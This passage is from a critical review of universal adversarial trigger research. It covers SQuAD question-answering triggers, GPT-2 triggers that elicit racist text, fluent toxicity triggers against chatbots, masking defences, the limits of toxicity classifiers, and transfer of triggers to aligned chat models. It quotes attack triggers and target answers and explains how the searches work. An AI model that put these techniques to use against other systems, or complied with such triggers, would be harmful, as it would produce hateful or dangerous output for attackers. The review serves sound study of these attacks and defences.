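The "why" figure is the least certain because it rests on only 49 successes in 155 questions. If those questions were a random sample of all similar questions, the 95% confidence interval would be 25% to 39%, compared with 45% to 51% for "who" questions. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because SQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, so they are not independent. The search may also have used few "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues do not say how many of their 2,000 search examples were "why" questions, but if the share was the same as in the development set, there were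 only about 29. The main result still holds, since chance could not plausibly explain the rise from 0.6% to 31.6%.

They also built a second set of triggers against two BiDAF models at once, hoping they would work better on other models. The "why" trigger was the same. The other three were less successful on the original BiDAF, at 34.4% for "who", 39.4% for "when" and 42.9% for "where". Some later tests used this second set, so their results need to be compared with these lower figures.

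### Changing the target answer

Triggers do not seem to work only because the model reacts to something in the target answer itself, such as its violence. Wallace and colleagues tested this by replacing the target in each trigger and leaving the other words unchanged. "Jeff dean" succeeded on 40.8% of "who" questions, "april 2015" on 45.3% of "when" questions and "los angeles" on 49.2% of "where" questions. "Bomb in the classroom" succeeded on 44.5% of "why" questions, compared with 31.6% for the original target.

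The violence therefore seems incidental, as the success of the three harmless targets already suggested. The "why" test adds little on this point, because it replaced one violent phrase with another, and nobody reported a trial with a harmless reason such as "to save money". But "bomb in the classroom" is a poor answer to a "why" question and does not fit grammatically after "because". If it still succeeds more often than a proper statement of purpose, the words in front of it must account for much of the trigger's success.

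In the other three tests, the new target was the same type as the old one (a person, a date or a city). Putting a person's name in the "when" trigger would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the surrounding words can make the model give an answer of the wrong type.

### Matching the question word

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a way to answer many questions without much reading, which is to choose a span of the right type that is close to words from the question. One example asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists several palaces and churches with their dates, and the right answer is the date next to "St. Kazimierz Church", so a reader can find it without understanding that the list gives examples of building activity.

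Weissenborn and colleagues built a model called FastQA to test how far this rule goes. For each passage word, FastQA receives two extra numbers, which show whether the word occurs in the question and how similar it is to the question's words. It lacks BiDAF's main feature, a layer that compares the passage and the question word by word. FastQA was still competitive with more complex models, and the researchers found that its answers mostly followed the rule.

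A trigger could exploit both parts of the rule by including a name, date or place of the right type and surrounding it with words that are likely to be in the question. Wallace and colleagues tested the first part by cutting every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "when?". With the trigger in the passage, BiDAF gave the target answer to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions. They concluded that the model picks the target because it seems to fit the type of question.

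This is the most striking result in the analysis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the answer's type. Every trigger in both sets contains the question word it was built for, and the second "who" trigger contains "who" three times. When the question is just "who?", the words next to the target answer match the whole question. So the model could be following the second part of the rule, nearness to question words, and still produce this result. The analysis also gives no figure for how often the target answer alone would fool the model on a one-word question. That rate could be high for "when", since the date alone fooled the model on 28.6% of full questions.

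The comparison with full questions also shows that BiDAF uses more than the question word. The "who" trigger fails slightly more than half the time when BiDAF receives the whole question, but never when it receives only "who?". The remaining words of the question must therefore be directing the model to other parts of the passage, often strongly enough to override the trigger.

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested BiDAF, without any attack, on only the beginning of each SQuAD question. Its F1 was 77.2 with the full question, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with only the first. In one example, the question is when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains the date November 2014. BiDAF answers with that date whether it is given the full question or only the word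 "when".

Wallace and colleagues cite this work for the claim that predictions "often stay the same" when only the question word is left. An F1 of 14.9 supports that claim only weakly. The score doesn't strictly contradict it, since a wrong prediction can also stay the same, and a question that starts "In what year" loses its question word when only the first word remains. But the example about Sony is clearly not typical of SQuAD.

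*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that repeatedly removes the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words were left, and people who saw only those words did much worse than the models. However, the procedure keeps whichever words preserve the prediction, so the remaining words need not include "who" or "when".

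### Words that usually surround answers

A simpler explanation is that the trigger contains words that often stand next to answers in SQuAD. "Because" often comes before a reason, so a model might learn to look for an answer after it. To measure such connections, Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

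PMI(word, type) = log [ p(word, type) / (p(word) × p(type)) ]

They collected the four tokens before and the four tokens after each correct answer, and calculated the PMI between each token and the question type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the collected tokens come from "why" questions, 0.1% are the word "because", and 0.05% are both. If the word and the question type had no connection, only 2% of 0.1%, or 0.002%, would be both. The real share is 25 times as large, so the PMI is ln 25, or about 3.2. A PMI of 0 would mean no connection, and a negative PMI would mean that the word appears near answers to that type of question less often than expected by chance.

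A word that occurs only a few times can rank near the top by PMI if all those occurrences happen to be near answers to "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count to reduce this problem in a similar analysis of the inference task, but they do not say whether they did so for SQuAD. One of the high-ranking words they drew for "where" questions was "tesla", which probably reflects SQuAD's article about Nikola Tesla more than any general feature of questions about places.

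The "why" trigger only partly matches the ranking, since it combines ordinary signs of an answer with tokens that are unusual before one in SQuAD. "Because" has the highest PMI of all words that come before answers to "why" questions, and the semicolon ranks above 96% of them. But the colon is in the bottom 6% and "known" in the bottom 2%, while "why" and "how" never appear in the four tokens before such an answer.

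Wallace and colleagues then tried to build triggers from PMI alone. For each question type, they drew words at random from the ten with the highest PMI, placed them around the target answer and repeated this 20 times. The table gives BiDAF's results for the trigger that did best on average across their models.

| Question type | Target answer alone | Words chosen by PMI | Words chosen by the search |
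|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The paper describes the PMI triggers as slightly better than the target answer alone, which is accurate for "when" and "where" questions. For "who" questions, adding the PMI words nearly doubles the success rate, which is about a third of the improvement from the search. For "why" questions, adding them doesn't improve the success rate. The PMI trigger for "why" contains "because", but five other words separate it from the target answer. In the trigger found by the search, only a colon separates them.

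Word association had a stronger effect on the inference task, where words with a high PMI worked as triggers without any search. When Wallace and colleagues put "tv" in front of the second sentence of each pair, one model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 1.5% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. They saw no similar effect on SQuAD.

Still, the SQuAD test was not very demanding. It tried 20 random combinations of words in random order, whereas a single pass of the search scores hundreds of candidates and keeps the best. A fairer comparison would have let the search choose among high-PMI words, which would have separated the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the effort spent arranging it.

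### Order and position

Wallace and colleagues directly tested the effect of word order by shuffling the words around the target answer ten times for each trigger. In a separate test, they moved the unshuffled trigger from the start of the passage to the end. Both tests used the second set of triggers and had these success rates on BiDAF.

| Question type | Original trigger at the start | Average of ten shuffles | Best of ten shuffles | Original trigger at the end |
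|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

According to the paper's summary, the average success rate after shuffling is low, but the best shuffle "comes close to the original trigger", so several orders must work. This holds for "who", "when" and "where", but the best shuffle for "why" reached only about a fifth of the original rate. Ten shuffles found no other good order for "why", though they can't rule one out, because the six tokens in front of the target can be arranged in 720 ways. The averages for "who" and "where" are also higher than the summary suggests, since both triggers kept about 80% of their success in random order.

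The "why" trigger, the best known of the four, is therefore the least typical. It works more like a phrase, while the "who" and "where" triggers behave like loose collections of words. In those two, it matters that the question word is nearby, but its exact position matters much less. This fits the difference between the target answers, since a name or a place shows its type by itself, but the "why" target seems to need the right words immediately before it to pass as a reason.

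After shuffling, the "when" trigger averaged 21.2%, below the 28.6% that "january 2014" achieved with no added words. Extra text therefore doesn't help by itself, and badly arranged words can evidently make a model less likely to choose the target answer.

Wallace and colleagues also removed tokens one at a time, and every removal lowered the success rate on BiDAF. They don't report by how much. The drop from removing only the question word would have helped show how much the triggers depend on it.

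The paper says that many of the triggers are still effective at the end of a passage, and gives "why" as an example. "Why" is the only one of the four that improved when moved from the start to the end, and it improved by only nine questions. "Where" lost about a quarter of its success, while "who" and "when" lost more than 60%. At the end of the passage, the full "who" trigger did no better than the name alone had done at the start, and the full "when" trigger did half as well as the date alone. These drops matter to an attacker who can add a comment at the bottom of a page but can't change its opening.

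Part of the reason may be that the search optimised every trigger for the start of the passage, where no text comes before it. BiDAF reads in both directions, so at the end of a passage the preceding sentences affect how it represents the trigger. The model may also have learned to expect answers early in the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Look at the First Sentence* that about a third of the answers in SQuAD are in the first sentence, more than in any other. When they trained BiDAF only on questions with answers in the first sentence, its F1 was 72.9 on new questions of that kind and 4.3 on all others.

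That experiment shows that BiDAF can easily learn to prefer answers in a particular position, but the training set was deliberately extreme. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on all of SQuAD, its F1 was 88.7 for answers in the first sentence and 88.6 for the rest. If BiDAF is similar, ordinary training gives it little preference for early answers, and the first explanation is more likely. The second explanation would also have to account for the "why" trigger doing better at the end. Nobody has tested either explanation on the triggers.

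### Which shortcut the evidence supports

Wallace and colleagues conclude that SQuAD models rely too much on the type of the answer and on the words around it. The tests support this only for the two cues combined. The right type alone gets "donald trump" to 13.8%, and typical neighbouring words get it to 25.5%, both far short of 48.3%. The combination closely resembles the rule that Weissenborn and colleagues had described, in which the model favours a span that could answer this kind of question and has words from the question beside it.

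Models can answer many SQuAD questions by matching words and answer types. Sugawara and colleagues found that for 76.3% of the questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) reports that models learn to answer questions with such shortcuts earlier in training than harder ones, and that a large share of such questions in the training data keeps them from learning better methods later.

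However, models can learn more than one shortcut. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve: choosing from the first sentence, choosing from the sentence most like the question, and choosing the only name or other entity of the right type. They then tested the models on questions where only one shortcut worked. Both models did best with the first-sentence shortcut, but they also did better with either of the others than with none. If BiDAF has learned a similar mixture, a search that only lowers the loss would exploit all of those shortcuts at once, which could explain why no single test accounts for the triggers' success.

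If triggers depend on a target of the right type, one trigger for all "what" questions should do much worse, because a "what" question can ask for almost anything. Nobody has checked this. The four kinds of question in these experiments make up 23% of the SQuAD development set, and three of them nearly always ask for a person, a time or a place. It is also unclear why the trigger fails on some "who" questions with BiDAF. Perhaps the true answer to those questions has more of the question's words around it, but Wallace and colleagues did not compare them with the questions on which the trigger works.

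Newer models still use these shortcuts, though less. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) sorted SQuAD questions by whether a given shortcut would solve them and compared a model's accuracy on the two groups. Models with more training text or more parameters usually had smaller gaps. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on ten SQuAD models, including some of the most downloaded. BERT's accuracy was at least 11.6% lower, in relative terms, when the answer was not close to words from the question. For RoBERTa-large, a bigger model, the drop was 5.1%. When the answer was not the first entity of the right type, the drops were 3.7% for BERT and 1.3% for RoBERTa-large.

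On these figures, nearness to question words matters more than type, but Wallace and colleagues emphasized type after testing one-word questions. The two results are hard to compare because the later tests used other models and ordinary passages without triggers. RoBERTa-large's smaller gaps also don't show how often it would give an attacker's answer, because a search program looks for the arrangement of words that exploits a shortcut most strongly, and ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs rarely contain anything like it.

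## Triggers and answers written in free text

An attacker targeting a generative model can leave hateful words out of the trigger and search for tokens that make the model likely to produce hateful text it learned in training.

The attacker gives up some control over the output. A good language model continues whatever text the user supplies, so no trigger will make it write the same sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for any output similar in content to a set of target texts.

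### The GPT-2 experiment

The researchers attacked the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. At first they used racist tweets as the targets and other tweets in place of the user's text. They later got similar results with thirty short racist statements they wrote themselves and no user text, so the search needs very little data.

The search minimises this loss, averaged over the target texts and, where there are any, the user texts:

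Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | trigger, user's text, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

Here yᵢ is the next token of a target text, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given all the preceding text. The SQuAD search used −log p instead. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers −log p by 0.69 but lowers log(1 − p) by only 0.01. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers −log p by 0.05 and log(1 − p) by 0.69. The GPT-2 loss, as printed, therefore falls very little when an unlikely token becomes slightly more likely. That may suit an attacker who wants similar content rather than a particular sentence.

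The search returned a six-token trigger that is nonsense except for its last word, which names a racial group. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-2 this trigger and generated 100 samples, drawing each token from the ten most likely. They then repeated the test on a larger GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, using the trigger they had built for the smaller model. They labelled every sample from both models by hand.

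| Label | Small GPT-2 | Larger GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly racist | 63% | 58% |
| About race but not offensive | 20% | 18% |
| Offensive but not racist | 25% | 21% |
| Neither | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 110% | 100% |

The 2% in the last row agrees with the paper's statement that 98% of these samples were racial or offensive, so the extra ten points in the small model's column are probably in one of the first three rows. Wherever the mistake is, the racist share is far above the 2% that the word for the racial group produced alone. GPT-2 still wrote racist text when Wallace and colleagues replaced that word with the name of another group.

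The labels are less certain than the percentages make them look. One published sample in the "racist" category reads like a muddled news report about a politician's remarks, and another labeller might have put it in the second row.

A bigger gap for question answering is that all these samples came from the trigger alone. According to the paper's summary, GPT-2 produces racist output even after non-racial text, but the paper supports this with a few examples rather than a count. A question-answering model always receives a question too, and often a long passage, either of which could bring it back to an ordinary topic. Nobody knows how much this added text would change the 63% figure.

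### Whether geometry explains the trigger

The 2% comparison rules out the racial word as the sole cause, but it doesn't show that the exact nonsense before it matters. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, apparently on OPT-350M, which is about the same size as the larger GPT-2. They tried the trigger's four words in all 24 orders, and only 6 gave coherent racist text. The racial word came last in 5 of those 6. They also replaced that word with each of 100 random English words, and only 5 led to objectionable output. So the trigger needs a suitable last word and, usually, the right arrangement before it.

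Subhash and colleagues suggest an explanation based on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. If texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, racist texts lie close together in a region of their own. They suggest that the search finds tokens whose combined embedding falls in that region. The model would then process the trigger much as it would a racist sentence, and continue it accordingly, even though the trigger looks like gibberish to people. A longer trigger would work better because more tokens can approximate the meaning more closely.

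To test this, they ran ten groups of texts through the small GPT-2. One group held the trigger and three variants that named other racial groups. The others included the target statements, racist text that wasn't used in the search, and harmless sentences on various subjects. For each text, they averaged the 768 numbers that GPT-2's last layer produced for each token, then used the program UMAP to compress the average to between 3 and 250 numbers. The triggers were closer to the racist text than to the rest. This held on average across these sizes, several UMAP settings and four ways of measuring distance.

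Two other triggers, one supporting the flat-Earth theory and one opposing vaccination, were close to their target texts but also to sentences arguing the opposite. The geometry seems to have captured only the topic, which is a problem if it is meant to capture opinions. However, these triggers were also unreliable, sometimes making the model defend vaccination or a round Earth, as their closeness to both sides would predict.

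Subhash and colleagues warn that compressing the data may give an incomplete picture. They tried two other compression methods and chose UMAP because it gave the most useful insight, which makes a favourable picture more likely. The groups being compared may also differ in style as well as meaning, because ChatGPT wrote the harmless sentences and people wrote the target statements. A disjointed string of tokens could be closer to crude human writing because of style alone.

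The 18 failed orderings of the trigger would make a better test, because they contain the same words as the 6 that worked. If they are just as close to the racist text, closeness can't explain why only 6 worked. Subhash and colleagues do not report where the failed orderings lie. For now, the geometric account is a plausible description of one trigger, and nobody has shown that moving a text into the racist region causes racist output.

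### Fluent triggers in conversation

Nonsense triggers are easy to spot, and a voice assistant would probably never receive them, because its speech recogniser is built for ordinary language. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) looked for triggers that would pass as normal remarks. They had two chatbots, both using the small version of the conversational model DialoGPT, hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. Half the conversations started from neutral topics and half from more sensitive ones on Reddit. One bot attacked on the third turn, and the researchers checked whether the other bot's reply was toxic.

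They compared three kinds of attack. The first used a six-token trigger found by Wallace and colleagues' method. The second added a term to the objective that favors triggers to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. The third searched only for single trigger words and gave each one, with the conversation so far, to the attacking bot. The bot wrote ten candidate remarks from these, and toxicity classifiers, programs that score how offensive a text is, helped choose one.

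They judged fluency by perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Conversations without an attack had a perplexity of 39, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 39 equally likely tokens. The perplexity was about 160 for the strongest version of the third attack, 10,000 for the second and 10 million for the first. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of only about 50,000 on the original triggers.

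Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 100 conversations from each attack, with three workers rating each conversation. They found the third attack the most fluent, relevant and coherent. They judged the reply toxic about 20% of the time for all three attacks, so the third attack's greater fluency reduced its success little or not at all. Their agreement on toxicity was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers took the attacker's role themselves, they succeeded 10% of the time.

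But the fluent remarks were often offensive themselves. Mehrabi and colleagues tried three rules for choosing among the ten candidates. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from Perspective API, a classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Remark chosen | Average score of the remark | Average score of the reply | Fall in toxic replies when the trigger word was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 0.61 | 0.21 | 75% |
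| Least toxic of those above a threshold | 0.39 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Least toxic | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0% |

More toxic remarks drew more toxic replies. "Imperceptible" therefore means that the remark fits the conversation, not that a listener would find it innocent. Masking the optimised word made no difference for the least toxic remarks, which suggests that the word had little effect, although few replies in that group were toxic even before masking.

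These triggers are also less universal than earlier ones, because only the single word is fixed in advance and the bot writes the rest to suit the conversation. Someone planting text in a web page can't tailor it this way, since the question comes later.

### Masking the words responsible

Mehrabi and colleagues' defence begins when a classifier called Toxic-bert flags the bot's reply as toxic. One program finds the word in the reply that contributed most to the toxic score. Another finds the word in the attacker's remark that contributed most to the bot producing that word. The bot masks the word in the attacker's remark and writes a new reply, and the process repeats if the new reply is still toxic. Masking one word was enough for every attack except the one with the fluency term, where about 10% of cases needed up to three.

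Toxic-bert classified none of the replies as toxic after the defence was applied. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the process repeats until Toxic-bert no longer detects toxicity. A fairer test used GPT-2 and 100,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which often lead models into toxic text without any optimised trigger. One round of masking reduced toxic outputs by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to the Safety classifier. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to Toxic-bert, the classifier used in the defence.

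Changing the subject whenever a reply was toxic worked as well as masking when measured with Toxic-bert. Human raters preferred masking because the conversation still made sense, though they saw only 27 conversations for each defence. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail when no single word makes a sentence toxic. In question answering, masking might also hide a word that the model needs to answer correctly.

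### What a toxicity score measures

An exact match with a target answer is easy to count, but the toxicity of free text depends on who or what judges it. In Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment, the original nonsense triggers were the most effective according to the Safety classifier, but less effective than the two other main attacks according to Perspective API and Toxic-bert. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), which tested chatbots, reports that Perspective API agreed with Toxic-bert on 96.1% of decisions and with another classifier on 78.9%.

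High agreement with test labels doesn't prove that Perspective API is accurate. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that test labels for toxicity usually come from the same labelling scheme as its training data. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxicity in this sense is not the same as hate speech, and a calm, grammatical accusation of murder might not score highly.

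Perspective API also scores text without its context, so "to kill american people" gets the same score whether it is an accurate answer about a terrorist or an absurd one about Tesla's walks. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scores only the first 501 characters, so it can miss a hateful sentence late in a long answer. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a text is twice as harmful as one that scores 0.4.

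Results from different years may not be comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Nobody will be able to repeat such checks after December 31, 2026, the last day of the service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

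### From hateful text to compliance

GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests, but developers now train chat models to decline harmful ones, so attackers have changed their objective. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a search for tokens that make a model respond affirmatively to any instruction, including those it would normally refuse. Attackers no longer need examples of the harmful content for this search, because the request already specifies it.

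"Universal" therefore means something different for the newer triggers. The "why" trigger had to work on any passage, and the person asking was the victim, whereas the newer triggers have to work on any request, and the person asking is the attacker. A high success rate with the newer triggers shows that a model will help someone who wants harmful text, but not that it would insult someone who asked an ordinary question.

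A model's training can greatly affect how easily triggers break it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found that triggers transferred inconsistently between them. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to break, even with triggers built directly against them. Models trained only to imitate good answers refused many unsafe requests, but adding a trigger easily made them comply.

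### Toxic answers from newer models

A model can comply with a prompt without giving a very toxic reply. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) measured the toxicity of replies from four chat models with safety training, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Their method, EvoTox, starts with a question that might draw a harmful reply. A second model rephrases the question in five ways, and Perspective API scores the replies for toxicity. The wording that draws the most toxic reply goes into the next round, and the process runs for ten rounds.

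EvoTox found significantly more toxic replies than existing jailbreak prompts or AutoDAN, an automated search for prompts that models won't refuse. When test sessions were paired at random, EvoTox's highest toxicity score beat the other method's more than 90% of the time. Models refused AutoDAN's prompts least often, but their replies were much less toxic, so the share of requests a model accepts is a poor measure of how offensive its answers are. Even EvoTox's average score levelled off at about 0.35 in preliminary tests, below the 0.5 that Mehrabi and colleagues required to count a reply as toxic.

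Shelar and Desell (2025) also evolved fluent prompts in *ToxSearch*, using Llama 3.1 8B, and found that toxicity fell by roughly half on most other models. Neither method produces a universal trigger, since each prompt is a complete question, and neither adds text to a passage.

No published study appears to have measured how often a current model gives a toxic answer to an ordinary question because someone put an optimised trigger in the passage. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) searches for universal triggers, but ones that make models less useful, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants passages that lead to incorrect answers, not offensive ones. The GPT-2 percentages don't provide this rate, because GPT-2 had no safety training and the counted samples contained no question. EvoTox doesn't provide it either, because its toxic replies are to questions reworded to provoke them.

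## Whether triggers transfer to other models

An attacker who can't see inside the model behind a search engine has to build a trigger on another model and hope that it still works. When researchers say that a trigger transfers, they may mean only that it sometimes produces the target answer on a model that wasn't used to build it. They may also mean that it does so more often than inserting the target answer alone would, so the optimised words contribute something. Or they may mean that it works reliably on most models an attacker might encounter. The 2019 question-answering results strongly support the first claim, give uneven support to the second and don't support the third.

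### QANet, ELMo and the character model

Wallace and colleagues tested their SQuAD triggers on three models they had not used in the search: QANet, the ELMo-based BiDAF and the character model, a BiDAF that reads words letter by letter. They tried both sets of triggers, one from a single BiDAF and one from two BiDAFs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The table shows how often each model returned exactly the target answer.

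| Question type | Model | Target answer alone | Trigger from one source model | Trigger from two source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | QANet | 3.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Why | ELMo | 12.9% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Why | Character | 0.0% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Who | QANet | 14.5% | 21.9% | 28.9% |
| Who | ELMo | 1.0% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Who | Character | 10.4% | 15.4% | 33.5% |
| When | QANet | 19.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
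| When | ELMo | 26.5% | 31.4% | 24.8% |
| When | Character | 7.7% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Where | QANet | 5.4% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Where | ELMo | 0.6% | 5.9% | 30.7% |
| Where | Character | 0.2% | 9.4% | 8.4% |

Every trigger had some success on every model. The triggers from one source model, BiDAF, beat the target answer alone in all twelve tests on other models. The "why" trigger raised the success rate by 36.8 percentage points on ELMo, while the "when" trigger raised it by only 1.6 points on QANet, or about 11 of 713 questions, which could easily be chance. On average, these triggers succeeded 18.4% of the time on the other models, compared with 8.5% for the target answers alone. That is less than half their 42.7% success rate on BiDAF.

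No trigger in the table fooled any of the three models on more than half of the questions. The best result was on ELMo, where the trigger for "why" questions succeeded on 77 of 155.

Higher accuracy on unaltered passages did not protect a model from triggers. The ELMo model was the most accurate of the four, with an exact match of 71.6% on SQuAD, but it gave the target answer to 49.7% of "why" questions when the passage contained the "why" trigger. That is more than the 44.5% of "why" questions it answered exactly right without the trigger.

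The triggers almost never made the same model answer "donald trump" or, with the triggers from one source, "new york". Capital letters may be part of the reason. Wallace and colleagues converted all of BiDAF's text to lower case, but ELMo builds its word representations from characters, so a missing capital can change how it represents a name. The target for "why" has only one word that would normally need a capital. Wallace and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't fully explain the results, since the second "where" trigger reached 30.7% on ELMo with the target "new york".

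### Adding a second source model

A search that uses only one model can exploit quirks that no other model shares. Wallace and colleagues added the second BiDAF to reduce this problem. They report that it improved transfer for every question type except "why", for which the search returned the same trigger.

The other nine tests also improved on average, from 15.2% to 21.3%, but two results fell and one rose by only 0.4 points. More than three-quarters of the total gain came from "where" on ELMo and "who" on the character model. On ELMo, the "when" trigger with its optimised words did worse, at 24.8% (177 questions), than the date alone, at 26.5% (189 questions).

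Two copies of BiDAF are also a weak test of whether using a variety of source models helps, because they share a design, word embeddings and a training set. A search that combined BiDAF with QANet would have been a clearer test.

Wallace and colleagues also made triggers from word associations, without gradients, and the results leave it unclear how much the gradient search contributes on other models. On "why" questions, these triggers failed completely on all three models. On the other nine tests, their success rate averaged 18.0%, slightly more than the gradient-built triggers from one source and less than those from two. On "who" questions, the association trigger succeeded against the character model 32.5% of the time, twice as often as the trigger from one BiDAF. The comparison favours the association triggers, since Wallace and colleagues picked the best of twenty by its average success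 on five models, including the three tested. Even so, an attacker who can query the target model may not need gradients for names, dates and places.

Triggers transferred much better on the inference task. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using the averaged gradients of two models with different designs, then tested them on a third model, which used ELMo and played no part in the search. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, each of five single-word triggers cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to about 1% or less. The goal was easier on this task, because any wrong label counted as a success. The models were also trained on the same examples.

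The question-answering models in the 2019 study were all trained on SQuAD, so the results measure transfer between models that learned from the same questions. Wallace and colleagues left triggers that work across datasets to future work. An outsider attacking a commercial system may not know what data it was trained on.

### The 72% figure

The best-known result from the 2019 paper, given in its abstract, is that triggers cause 72% of "why" questions in SQuAD to be answered "to kill american people". Wallace and colleagues got this figure for ELMo after changing the trigger. The figure for BiDAF was 31.6%.

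The trigger was shortened by removing tokens while querying the ELMo model and keeping the version that fooled it most often. This dropped "known", the semicolon and the colon, leaving "why how because to kill american people." With the shorter trigger, ELMo gave the target answer to 113 of 155 questions (72.9%), up from 49.7%.

Wallace and colleagues do not mention using separate questions to choose which tokens to remove. If they chose the trigger and measured its success on the same 155 questions, the figure is somewhat too high, because the best-scoring version would have won partly by luck. The error is probably modest. Each of the six optimised tokens can be kept or dropped, which gives 64 versions. Even if all were equally good and chance affected each one independently, picking the best would overstate its success by only about nine points on average. The shorter trigger gained 23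 points, so most of that gain is likely to be real.

A bigger problem is that 72.9% is not a pure transfer result. The attacker needs no gradients from ELMo, but does need to try many versions of the trigger on it and read the answers. This is easy with a model on one's own computer, but much harder with a search engine that must first find and read an edited web page. An attacker who could not query ELMo would have had the 49.7% trigger.

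Shortening helped the other triggers too, but unevenly. On ELMo, the best version reached 51.3% for "where", 42.8% for "when" and only 9.5% for "who". The shortened "where" trigger consists only of the target answer and four copies of the question word. Some tokens that helped on BiDAF therefore made the triggers less effective on ELMo. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the original triggers were overfitted to BiDAF. They give no results for the shorter triggers on QANet or the character model.

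### Searching through a hidden layer

Wallace and colleagues' search looks at the model's final output. Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, instead chose one of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, and looked for a trigger that would disturb it as much as possible. If t is the current trigger's embeddings and t′ those of a replacement, the estimated change in the layer's output is

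J(t′ − t)

where J is the table of rates at which each number in the layer changes with each number in the embeddings. The search tries to make this change large, expecting the disturbance to pass through the remaining layers and alter the prediction. It doesn't need the correct answers.

Researchers tested whether three-token triggers transfer among BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. They measured the fooling rate, the share of inputs on which the prediction changes at all. The rate averaged 39.8% over 18 combinations of source model, attacked model and task, compared with 30.5% for a version of a 2019 method that they adapted to work without correct answers.

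The improvement depended heavily on the task. The average rose from 32.5% to 50.7% for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, but only from 29.1% to 31.6% for film reviews, where the older method did better in 4 of the 18 combinations. Transfer also depended on direction. On the paraphrase task, triggers from ALBERT changed 69.1% of RoBERTa's predictions, but triggers from RoBERTa changed only 32.1% of ALBERT's.

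On the models used for the search, the two methods were about equally strong, so the new method's advantage was only in transfer. But the new method has two extra settings, the layer and a number that controls how the search measures the change. Tsymboi and colleagues tried 72 combinations of these, so some of the gain may come from having more triggers to choose from. This took an estimated 325 hours of GPU time, compared with 5 for the older method.

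None of this shows that the method would make a reading comprehension model give a chosen answer. All the tasks were classification, with two possible labels in the transfer tests. In the task closest to question answering, the model only decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Changing one label to another is much easier than making a model select a particular phrase from a passage. A change from a wrong label to the right one also counts as fooling the model.

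### Chat models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported in 2023 that triggers built on open chat models also worked on commercial ones. These triggers succeed if the model gives a harmful reply, rather than a specific target answer. Meade and colleagues examined how far that finding extends. They call transfer consistent if a trigger works on most other models, and a search reliable if most runs produce a good trigger.

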